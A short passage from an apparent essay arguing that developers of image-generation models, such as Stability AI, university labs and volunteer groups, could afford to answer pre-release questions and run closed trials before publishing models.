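Stability AI could also have managed the cost. According to the same column, the company planned to charge for special access, so customers could have paid for at least part of a closed trial. Answering the questions takes much work only for a group that is about to release something new; a student publishing yet another image model could do it in an afternoon. Alibaba should have to answer them as well.

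The objection is stronger for a university laboratory or a group of volunteers with nothing to sell. Their funders can pay for testing and hosting as part of the grant, just as they pay for processors. Artists and researchers would still have to wait or accept a company's rules in the meantime. In 2022, that would have meant a few more months with DALL-E, Midjourney and DreamStudio.
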